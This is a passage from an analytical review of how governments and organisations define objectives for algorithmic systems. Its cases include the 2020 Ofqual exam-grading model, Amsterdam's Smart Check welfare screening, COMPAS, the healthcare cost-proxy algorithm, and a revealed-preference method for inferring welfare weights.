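None of Ofqual's five aims mentions the national distribution of grades. The aim of keeping that distribution stable came from the minister's direction. Ofqual expected its aims to conflict and planned to seek "an optimal balance". It ranked transparency below the others but did not rank the rest. The aims were public, but nobody had said how much accuracy for individual pupils the government would give up to keep the distribution stable.

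The consultation gives some support to Sunstein's account. While 89% of respondents agreed with the five aims, only 54% agreed that statistics should generally count for more than teachers' grades, and 45% agreed that the model should ignore whether a school's results had been improving. Agreement was higher on another point of detail, with 64% agreeing that Ofqual should not adjust grades to correct for possible bias between social groups. These percentages are a weak guide to public opinion because respondents chose to take part and some of the questions were technical.

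Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades because earlier research had found that teachers rank their pupils well but overestimate about a third of grades and underestimate about a sixth. Under the teachers' grades, the share of A-level entries awarded the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%.

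The model therefore predicted a distribution of grades for each school in each subject, then gave out those grades in rank order. In outline, the predicted share of a school's pupils at a given grade was

*C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *C* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The term *q* is the share that national data would predict for this year's pupils, given their results in earlier exams, and *p* is the same prediction for the school's previous pupils. The fraction *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on record.

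Suppose 8% of a school's history pupils usually get an A. National data predict that 16% of this year's class will get one, compared with 12% of earlier classes, and every pupil's earlier results are available. The model predicts 8% + (16% − 12%) = 12%, which is three pupils in a class of 25. If the teacher gave six pupils As, those ranked fourth, fifth and sixth get Bs, however good their own work was. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had ever got an A could get one only if the class as a whole had done better in earlier exams than previous classes had.

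The model couldn't treat small classes this way, because one pupil in a class of four is a quarter of the distribution. Where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting current and past entries, Ofqual put more weight on the teachers' grades. This was statistically sensible, but the results in those classes still reflected the teachers' optimism, and Coyle points out that affluent private schools had many such classes. The share of A-level entries graded A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias between groups of students. Individuals could still have been treated unjustly, because comparing the averages of large groups would not detect an unfair grade given to the strongest pupil at a weak school.

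Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a pupil can lose a university place over one grade. After four days of protest, the government gave up the stable grade distribution it had ordered Ofqual to protect. It withdrew the calculated results, and pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

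Coyle calls this a remarkable example of how badly an algorithm can work without well-defined goals. The record fits a slightly different claim, that the goals were known but conflicted, and that officials did not have to defend a choice between them until pupils had opened their results. Ofqual's report candidly acknowledges that some students would inevitably get lower grades than they would have earned, and that under-grading a significant proportion of them would be the more serious error. It then explains why Ofqual nevertheless kept overall results broadly in line with earlier years, but Ofqual published the report on results day. Coyle's claim that statisticians might have given warning is better supported. Ofqual had issued a factsheet about the model, but its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) reserved the precise details for results days.

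A similar conflict exists in ordinary exam years, when exam boards also use statistical predictions to keep national standards steady. But in those years each pupil sits an exam and can see the grade as a judgement of her own work. In 2020, pupils sat no exams, and a pupil whose grade was lowered could see that this was because of how others at her school had done.

### The case for stating the aim

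Sunstein defended silence in 1995 but later co-wrote one of the best arguments against it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), written with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and two others, points out that it is hard to prove that a human decision-maker discriminated. An employer can give a respectable reason for rejecting a candidate, and may even believe it. If an algorithm made the decision, an investigator can read its objective, examine its training data, and rerun the case with one fact changed, provided the law requires the algorithm's owners to keep records and disclose them. The paper argues that having to specify an algorithm's objective precisely makes trade-offs between competing values visible.

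The trade-offs remain when aims are left unstated. If ministers never decide between jobs and repayment, the official who handles each loan application decides, and officials may not all decide the same way. A firm that is refused a loan can't tell which aim it failed to meet. The vagueness benefits the people who negotiated the compromise but may harm people who had no part in the negotiation.

*Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (Manley, 2020) gives an example of a public body that was explicit about such a trade-off. Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge built a tool to predict whether a suspect would reoffend. Its designers gave more weight to "dangerous errors", such as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, than to "cautious errors", such as holding someone who would not have reoffended. As a result, the tool makes about twice as many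 cautious errors as dangerous ones. Critics can argue that this ratio is too harsh or too lenient, but a custody sergeant who relies on instinct gives them no ratio to dispute. Manley wants policymakers to state and justify such weights, even if the weights are equal.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from a study of bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A judge decided whether to jail or release each defendant before trial. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk. They then compared the outcomes of the judges' decisions with what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

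No court used the model, but in simulation it reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with the same number of failures to appear. That second result meant jailing about 15 of every 100 defendants, compared with the judges' 26. Coyle's commentary describes a similar figure as a 40% cut in the American prison population with the same rate of reoffending, but the study covered detention before trial in one city and mainly measured missed court dates. Nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from similar defendants who had been released. They checked the result by using the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others with similar cases.

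Coyle worries that such a system might recommend jail for a higher proportion of people from minority groups. The study measured how preventing that would affect court attendance. With no constraint on race, Black and Hispanic defendants would have made up 90% of those jailed, compared with 89% under the judges. When the researchers required the model to release every racial group at the same rate, failures to appear still fell by 23%. Equal treatment and court attendance turned out to conflict only slightly. Nobody could have known this while both aims remained implicit, so stating aims can sometimes calm a dispute.

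The 24.7% and the 41.9% come from two uses of the same predictions, and the study doesn't settle whether a city should want fewer missed court dates or fewer people in jail. A city that chose a mixture would have to decide how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify jailing one more person. It might also care more about violence than about court attendance, and would then need a different target variable. The researchers warn that judges may have aims the data do not record. A judge might release a risky defendant because the defendant has children at home. A comparison based on missed court dates would count this as a mistake, although the judge may have been pursuing an aim that many people share.

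### Smart Check in Amsterdam

The exam regulator worked quickly in an emergency, but Amsterdam had several years to build Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications and flag those that deserved investigation. The city wrote down what the model was for, chose a definition of fairness and tested the model against it. It later gave journalists the code and ran their analyses on its data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis.

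The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants while finding errors in a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. More than half of investigations found nothing wrong, and an investigation can involve bank statements, a summons to city hall or an unannounced home visit. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

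The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, but still had to decide what would make the model fair. The figures for the first version show how much depended on that decision.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
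| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the share of flags that were wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected equalising the share of flags that were wrong, because it considered that a measure of efficiency more than of harm to vulnerable groups.

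Under that choice, the model could pass the city's test and still wrongly flag blameless non-Dutch applicants more often than blameless Dutch ones. The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones needed no investigation. Suppose the city had brought the wrongly flagged share down to 13.7% of each group. Because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants were blameless, about 34% of those blameless applicants would have been wrongly flagged, against 26% of the blameless Dutch applicants.

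The first version failed that test because it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers changed the weight of each group's past cases in training, and the gap almost disappeared. The city then published an Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, which claimed that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than staff did.

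In 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold set too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess flagging, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. In November 2023, the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot.

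Because the city had stated its standard, officials could see that the model had failed, and they stopped using it. The same tests had shown that human caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, which nobody had measured before. But the city went back to those caseworkers and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. One of the model's developers called this "a bit like no decision".

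Stating the aims did not win over the people Smart Check would assess. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022, the council still asked the city to end the experiment, saying it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A city web page, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention its request to end the experiment.

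The council objected to the aim of looking for suspects among people who apply for help, so a better definition of fairness would not have satisfied it. Its members wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and the city's distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. Such a system could use much of the same data. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members feared another scandal. They had some reason to fear one, because an earlier national algorithm had helped to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

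Elected politicians had not debated the aim either. City councillors learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin, after years of work on the system. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they still had not discussed what counts as bias or when profiling is justified. Amsterdam was open about how it would measure fairness, but its officials had chosen the system's purpose themselves. The case is therefore a poor test of what happens when politicians openly decide an aim.

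### When a supplier chooses the objective

Amsterdam built its own model and knew what it had chosen. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes American agencies that buy such systems, often without knowing what choices have been made. If an agency doesn't decide what the system predicts, how it treats uncertainty, and whether it should err towards false alarms or missed cases, the supplier does. A private company may then settle the political dispute that Coyle expects automation to reopen, without either side knowing.

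Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The case went to Wisconsin's highest court, but no court could establish how the tool used gender. The state said the tool compared each offender with others of the same sex. A raw score that puts a woman in the riskiest tenth of women might put a man in only the riskiest third of men, so the same answers could give her a "high" rating and him a "medium" one. Whether courts should compare people in this way is a constitutional question. Mulligan and Bamberger find no evidence that the state ever deliberated about it, and the state appears to have left the decision to the vendor.

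Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could supply the algorithm and details of how its developers had built it. Most produced no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how anyone would measure success. Some agencies may have answered the requests badly, but agencies without these records could not have checked whether the product served their aims.

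Mulligan and Bamberger blame a procurement mindset. Purchasing rules in the United States promote low prices and fair competition between bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. The rules for policy decisions, by contrast, require agencies to give reasons and let the public take part. An agency would have to explain a threshold for investigating welfare claimants if it set the threshold by regulation, but it may never have to if it buys software with the threshold built in. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such design choices as policy, with expert advice, public scrutiny and software that shows users the value judgements it contains.

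The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, approaches the same gap through documentation. NIST asks organisations to record a system's intended purpose, the setting in which people will use it, and the laws and norms that apply there. They should also document their mission and their goals for the technology, define its business value, decide how much risk they will tolerate, and elicit requirements from the relevant people. Where desirable qualities conflict, NIST wants organisations to resolve the trade-off transparently and justify the result.

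An agency that followed this advice would have something to send Brauneis and Goodman, but it could satisfy much of the advice with a sentence as vague as the policy itself, such as "to allocate housing help fairly and efficiently". The entry on risk is harder to answer vaguely, because an agency that writes down how many blameless people it is prepared to investigate has made part of its trade-off public. NIST lets the organisation decide who makes that judgement. Amsterdam could have filled in almost every entry, but its Participation Council would still have objected to the purpose.

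### Withheld or undecided

The exam grades and Smart Check are well documented because they failed in public. A government that automates a vague policy without provoking protest or a press investigation leaves much less of a record, so we can't tell from these two cases how often automation reopens a dispute. We also can't compare either case with one in which officials handled the same policy but left its aims vague. Any substitute for exams would probably have angered many people in 2020, and a model with Smart Check's threshold would have flagged too many applicants whatever its owners had said about fairness.

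Although Amsterdam is a single case, it disproves the general claims that governments cannot state what they want from an algorithm and that a precise definition of fairness is enough to secure consent. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a similar reaction in a study of benefit recipients, where the promise of a right of appeal raised trust in AI decisions only slightly and did not change people's basic opposition.

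Coyle and Weller show that vagueness can be useful to politicians, but not that any particular politician was vague for that reason. The Wisconsin officials who never decided how COMPAS should treat gender may have been protecting a delicate compromise, but it is at least as likely that the question never occurred to them. Other officials may fear blame or, as Lindblom would predict, may be waiting to see concrete options. Researchers can rarely tell from documents which explanation is right. Economists can try to infer a policy's priorities from the decisions made under it, but this would not explain why officials left those priorities unstated. To find out, researchers have to interview the people who set goals and watch them work, and an official who is vague on purpose has good reason to be vague with researchers too.

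## What interviews and field studies show about goal-setting in organisations

In the main interview studies of AI projects, the participants were data scientists and engineers, who usually receive a goal from someone else. They can describe what a manager asked for and what they did with the request, but they can only guess why the manager put it that way. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how technical teams handle vague goals than of why those goals are vague.

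### What managers ask for

The best known of these studies is *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), by RAND, an American policy institute. The researchers asked 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and academia why AI projects fail. Those from industry most often blamed leaders who had misunderstood the problem they wanted AI to solve, or had not explained it properly to technical staff.

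ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* repeats an example from the report. A manager asks for a model that will set the price of a product. The data scientists build one that finds the price that sells the most items, but the manager wanted the price with the best profit margin. Suppose each item costs £6 to make, and the firm can sell 1,000 at £8, 500 at £12 or 100 at £20 (the figures are invented). A model that maximises the number of items sold would choose £8, for a profit of £2,000. But "the best profit margin" is ambiguous too, because it could mean the margin on each item or the total profit. The margin per item is highest at £20, but total profit is £1,400 at that price and £3,000 at £12. A data scientist could resolve this by asking the manager one question, if the manager was available.

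The interviewees also blamed poor data, too little investment in infrastructure, and attempts to solve problems too hard for current technology. Some admitted that data scientists get distracted by the latest techniques. RAND advises leaders to make sure technical staff understand what a project is for, and to commit each product team to one specific problem for at least a year. A long commitment protects the team from shifting priorities, but a team that misunderstands the problem at the start may also spend longer working on the wrong one.

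Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most interviewees were engineers without management roles, so the results may exaggerate the leaders' share of the blame. The manager in the pricing example might reply that nobody asked her what the price was meant to achieve. RAND also asked about failures without comparing them with successes, and many successful projects may have begun with an equally unclear request that somebody clarified in time.

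RAND conducted 65 interviews about why AI projects fail. It did not measure how often they fail, and the interviews could not have produced a failure rate. The 80% figure that press coverage often credits to RAND comes from research that RAND cited. ITPro attributes it correctly, but the Tom's Hardware headline, *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail*, gives the impression that it was RAND's own finding.

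Researchers who watch a project as it happens rely less on one side's memory of it. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford and two colleagues spent October 2019 to December 2023 among software developers at a multinational fashion company. In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, Karunakaran traces disappointing results to the very early contact between developers and other employees. This fits what RAND's interviewees said about badly explained problems, though it comes from a single firm.

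### How a data team settles on a target

Passi and Barocas observed a corporate data science team for eighteen months. The company sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car, and in one project its managers wanted better leads. The data scientists hoped to learn from the dealers' past decisions which leads were worth having, but they lacked the records. They used credit scores instead, and a good lead came to mean a person with a good enough score.

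Passi and Barocas describe this as a negotiated translation, in which business staff and data scientists keep adjusting the question until the data can answer it and the business still wants the answer. The borrowers took no part in the negotiation, although someone with a low score and a steady income might have been a good customer for a dealer.

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight from education and seven from healthcare. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is to hand. In the first part of each one-hour interview, the participant described how the target variable had been chosen in a past project. In the second, the participant chose what to predict in an invented project, such as identifying students at academic risk, and then reconsidered after seeing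 how accurately a model could predict each option.

The participants judged a possible target by five criteria.

| Criterion | Question about the target | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does it capture the construct? | Time spent in an emergency department may reflect crowding as well as illness |
| Predictive performance | Can a model predict it accurately? | One participant required a score of at least 0.7 on a standard measure |
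| Simplicity | Can staff explain and maintain it? | An essay-scoring company chose a single output over a more sophisticated model with several |
| Resource requirements | Can the organisation afford it? | A tutoring company made do with existing test scores because more tests would take up lesson time |
| Portability | Will it work in other places? | A veterinary project used coarse health data so that its model would work across clinics |

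A score of 0.7 means a model has a 70% chance of ranking a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Several participants had fixed cut-offs like this for accuracy but were flexible about validity, especially when they thought little was at stake. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy can be measured with one number, whereas judging validity requires several kinds of evidence. A team comparing two targets will therefore notice a loss of accuracy immediately, but may overlook a loss of validity unless someone checks for it.

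When a target failed on one of the criteria, the participants used five strategies to fix it. One was "piggybacking", which means reusing a formulation from an earlier project. For example, the essay-scoring company, which graded essays from one to six, adopted the usual measure of agreement with human markers. This measure penalises an error of two marks four times as heavily as an error of one, so a model can do well by avoiding the extremes. The company's model almost never gave a six, and some students rewrote an essay 30 or even 60 times trying to get one before the company changed the measure.

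"Composing" combines several outcomes into one target. A participant who wanted to measure "academic work ethic" trained a model to predict students' school grades from their standardised test scores, and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. The participant, who also taught first-year students, noticed that those with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework. The work ethic predictions also matched who stayed at college and graduated. But a student who works nights to support a family could also get lower grades than predicted, and might also be more likely to drop out.

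"Swapping" replaces one outcome with another. One participant, who was predicting complications of diabetes, started with heart disease but found it hard to predict. The participant switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the available blood markers. Those markers were so close to how kidney function was defined that the model may have learned little of interest. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more if doctors were going to use the model.

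The remaining strategies had better checks. In "bridging", a team predicts something that is easy to obtain and tests it against a trusted measure that is available for only some cases. For example, a learning platform had reading-test scores from a small fraction of its schools, so it estimated reading ability from how pupils handled an early lesson and compared the estimates with those scores. In "refining", a team makes small changes to a definition. One participant worked with a vet on rules for identifying animal diseases from clinical records, and they corrected the rules 20 to 30 times after finding animals that the rules had misclassified.

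Swapping deserves the most scrutiny because it can change what a system is for. A hospital that asked for a model of diabetes complications would get a model of kidney function instead. Unless the data scientist explained the change, staff might assume that patients with low scores were also at low risk of heart disease.

Other staff can also push a project towards a less valid target. One participant used several outcomes to estimate how engaged students were with a learning product. When the model showed no improvement from a new feature, the product managers and software engineers who believed in the feature distrusted the model. The participant went back to a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data", though they still thought the combined measure was more valid. Asking stakeholders what to measure won't improve a target if they accept only measures that confirm what they already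 think.

Only one participant described dropping a project because of a flaw in the target. The team wanted to find patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease, and its model predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, so the model had learned only from them and might not work on everyone else. The team considered several workarounds but gave up, despite strong support within the organisation. The participant later came across a method from biostatistics that might have saved the project.

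The problem had not shown up in any accuracy score. The participant noticed it partly because of a personal interest in biostatistics, and another data scientist might have put the model into use. The interviews can't show how often that happens, because Guerdan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, and participants could describe only the flaws that someone had spotted.

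### Healthcare need and the cost of care

Jacobs and Wallach use the example of models that chose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care. These models show how much can depend on the choice of target. Researchers have studied one widely used algorithm of this kind in detail.

Cost does well on most of the five criteria. Insurers already record it for every patient, in the same form everywhere, a model can predict it reasonably well, and it is simple to explain. It is also a plausible proxy, since very sick people tend to need expensive care and the programmes are partly meant to save money by preventing emergencies.

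*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had poorer access to it, so the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were.

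The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. But the scores were predictions of cost, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little sign of racial bias.

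To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same records, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a target that combined predictions of health and cost. This removed 84% of the bias, which they measured as the number of extra chronic conditions that Black patients had compared with white patients at the same score.

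This was a swap in the interviews' sense, but the researchers made it to improve validity rather than accuracy. The new target, a count of recorded conditions, probably still underestimates the need of people with poor access to care, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

### Starting from the concept or from the data

Social scientists traditionally measure a construct from the top down. A researcher measuring mathematical ability, for example, first decides what it consists of, then designs a test and gives it to students. Designers' value hierarchies also begin with the concept. The data scientists in the interviews worked mostly from the bottom up. They looked at what the records contained and asked which parts might stand in for what they wanted to know.

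They had little choice, since most couldn't collect new data. One of them said, "ultimately, you can't create data that don't exist." Handling the data also taught them things they might have missed when planning. The essay-scoring company learned what was wrong with its measure of agreement only when students kept failing to get a six. Participants also checked validity in practical ways, even if they didn't use the word. They compared the rate of a disease in their data with the known rate, or printed out essays and asked former teachers to explain the marks.

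The top-down approach has the advantage of fixing a standard before anyone is tempted to lower it. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "standard erosion" for the gradual loosening of one criterion over successive versions of a target. They found signs of it in several projects, where participants had accepted less validity in return for accuracy or simplicity. One remedy from the social sciences is pre-registration, in which researchers commit to their measures before they analyse any data. Guerdan and colleagues oppose requiring this of data scientists because it would stop them from correcting a target when they discover a problem.

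The healthcare algorithm supports the top-down side on one point. The developer could have used a target other than cost, because the records also contained patients' diagnoses. Someone needed to ask what "need" meant, and whether equally sick patients would get equal scores, before settling for the most convenient measure.

Guerdan and colleagues propose a compromise in which a team sets a minimum standard for each criterion at the start, then experiments freely. For the healthcare algorithm, a minimum standard of validity might be that Black and white patients with the same score should have a similar number of chronic illnesses. A score based on cost would have failed this standard. The compromise seems better than a fixed plan or no plan, but someone has to think of the right comparison in advance and be able to stop the project if the standard isn't met.

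The proposal also lets teams choose their own minimums. An educational technology company might accept less validity in return for a simpler system, as Guerdan and colleagues allow. Students whose essays the system marks could reasonably want a say in that choice.

### Who has a say in the objective

Official guidance recommends giving affected people such a say. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including United Nations bodies, governments and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to share out decision-making power, and 22 to anticipate risks. Other reasons included public trust and outside scrutiny.

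To find out what companies do, the researchers surveyed 130 people who work on AI and then interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one particular system. The respondents involved stakeholders mainly to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), or to make the system easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give the people affected by the system a say.

Kallina and colleagues class an interest in stakeholders' needs as a commercial motive. That may be unfair to some respondents, who could have ticked that answer with patients or tenants in mind rather than customers. The figures on who took part are clearer. While 58% of respondents had involved typical users, only 11% had involved people who were affected by the system without using it, although 32% said there were such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it.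 At least six in seven respondents whose systems affected the public had therefore left it out.

Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. This result is less certain because only about five respondents had involved the public at all, so the comparison could miss a modest difference.

When outsiders took part, they usually did so late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), and by that stage a team has normally decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out an objective with users or other affected people. Nearly all said that their own managers, or a client's, had set it, often through a process the interviewees found unclear. Three had used outside stakeholders to check whether the objective was worth pursuing. RAND's interviewees had complained that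 leaders explain goals badly to engineers, and these accounts suggest that the people affected have even less chance to correct a mistake.

Some managers may prefer not to hear from stakeholders. Eight of the ten interviewees said that stakeholders' wishes could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said they could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had warned of a serious risk to a vulnerable group, and said that management was interested only in the possible damage to the company's reputation.

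The survey relied on respondents' own accounts of their jobs, and most respondents were men based in the United Kingdom. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people interested in it, so companies in general may involve affected people even less than these figures suggest.

Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because similar gaps exist in non-commercial projects. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 academic articles about software that researchers developed with outside stakeholders. In most cases, the stakeholders had no power over the core objectives.

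Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good?!*, looked at projects that aim to do good, such as those applying data science to health or education for governments and charities. She proposed that developers ask what the problem is, who defines it, what part knowledge plays and what side effects might follow. After an exploratory survey of 99 conference contributions in the field, she concluded that people don't ask these questions often enough. She also observed that the governments and charities involved are likely to define a project's goals, supply its data, or both.

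Her main illustration is "the drug problem". For some people, the problem is that others use or sell drugs. For others, it is that users commit crimes to pay for drugs, become homeless or die young, and a few might say that there aren't enough drugs available. A police force that supplies arrest records will probably get a system that recommends where to patrol. The system may then send officers to places where they have already made many arrests, which are not necessarily where most people use drugs. A health service worried about deaths might want to know where to send treatment for overdoses, and would supply different data.

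Consulting more people would help, but Berendt warns that it may not be enough. Developers still have to turn what people say into a task with a defined result, and they may lose sight of the alternatives as they do. She suggests that developers describe the task modestly, as "deciding where to patrol" and not as "solving the drug problem", so everyone can see how much it leaves out. She also proposes "ethics pen-testing", modelled on the penetration tests in which security experts attack a computer system to find its weaknesses. The testers would look for ways a design might fail to serve the common good.

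Kallina and colleagues think companies are unlikely to change on their own, because they hold most of the decision-making power and their commercial interests often conflict with what affected communities need. They suggest a compulsory impact assessment at the start of a project, in which the developer would report how it had agreed the objective with affected communities. Such a report would also need to cover how the developer responded to objections. When Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check, the city changed some of the variables but kept the objective.

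## Inferring a policy's priorities from the decisions it made

Even when officials never say what a policy is for, economists can look at whom they decided to help and infer the values that would explain those decisions. This approach, called revealed preference, doesn't need the officials' cooperation, so researchers can use it where interviews would fail. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) applies it to programmes that rank people for help, such as cash payments to poor families.

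An agency that ranks one family above another may expect that family to gain more from the help, or may care more about that family. People who agree on which family would gain more can still disagree about which one matters more. To infer what an agency values, a researcher therefore needs to know how much each family would gain as well as how the agency ranked them.

### Two households

Suppose an agency can give a monthly grant to one of two households (the figures are invented). Household A would spend 200 pesos more each month on food and other needs. Household B would spend 100 more and save the rest. The agency counts extra spending as the benefit, so it ranks A first.

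A welfare weight is how much a policy counts a given benefit to one person relative to the same benefit to another. If *w*ᴬ and *w*ᴮ are the two households' weights, the agency's choice makes sense whenever

*w*ᴬ × 200 > *w*ᴮ × 100

which means that A's weight is more than half of B's. The agency might favour A or weight the two equally. It might even count a peso for A as worth only 60% of a peso for B, and A would still come first by 120 to 100. A's priority is therefore no proof of favour. If the agency had ranked B first, the evidence would be stronger, since B's weight would have to be more than twice A's.

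Comparing more households narrows the range. Suppose A is a large family and B a small one, and the agency gives all large families one weight and all small families another. It ranks a second large family, which would gain 120 pesos, below a second small family, which would gain 100. The weight for large families must then be less than 100/120, or 83%, of the weight for small ones. The first comparison showed that it is more than 50%. The agency therefore gives large families less weight than small ones, even though it ranked a large family first.

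### From a ranking to a set of weights

A real programme affects several outcomes, so Björkegren and colleagues use a longer formula. In simplified notation, the gain in welfare from helping one household is

*G* = *w*(*b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + *b*₃*d*₃ + *a*)

where *w* is the household's welfare weight. The terms *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the changes that the help would cause in three outcomes, which in their study are the household's spending, its young children's sick days and its older children's missed school days. Each *b* is the value placed on one unit of that outcome. The term *a* is the value of giving the help at all, whatever it does to the three outcomes. The two-household example is the special case with one outcome, *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.

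Each of a few household characteristics multiplies the welfare weight by some factor. For instance, if being indigenous multiplied the weight by 0.9 and each extra family member multiplied it by 1.1, an indigenous household with one extra member would have a weight of 0.99.

The researchers first estimate the changes *d* for every household. Nobody can observe the same household with and without a grant in the same month, so they compare similar households in places that did and did not get the programme, ideally in an experiment that assigned the places at random. Their main estimates come from a linear regression that lets the effect vary with a household's characteristics. They got similar results with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that splits households into many small groups to find where effects differ.

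They then look for the values of *w* and *b* that best explain the ranking. No agency is perfectly consistent, so the model adds a random error to each household's *G*. It treats the ranking as a series of picks, with the first household picked from the whole list, the second from those left, and so on. The probability that a given household comes next is

*e*^*G* / (the sum of *e*^*G* over all households not yet picked)

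This is an ordinal logit, a standard model for ranked data. If gains are measured in hundreds of pesos and both households have a weight of 1, *G* is 2 for A and 1 for B, and A has a 73% chance of ranking first under the model. If A's weight is a half instead, both households have a *G* of 1 and A's chance falls to 50%. A computer searches for the weights that make the actual ranking most probable. Only relative values can be inferred from the ranking, so the researchers set *a* to 1 and measure the other values against it.

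If every large family gained more than every small one, an agency that ranked large families first might have done so because they gained more or because it favoured large families, and no amount of data would show which. The researchers therefore need something that affects how much a family gains but not how much officials care about that family. They use fine details of who lives in the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If two families are otherwise alike and the one that gains more also ranks higher, officials probably took the gain itself into account.

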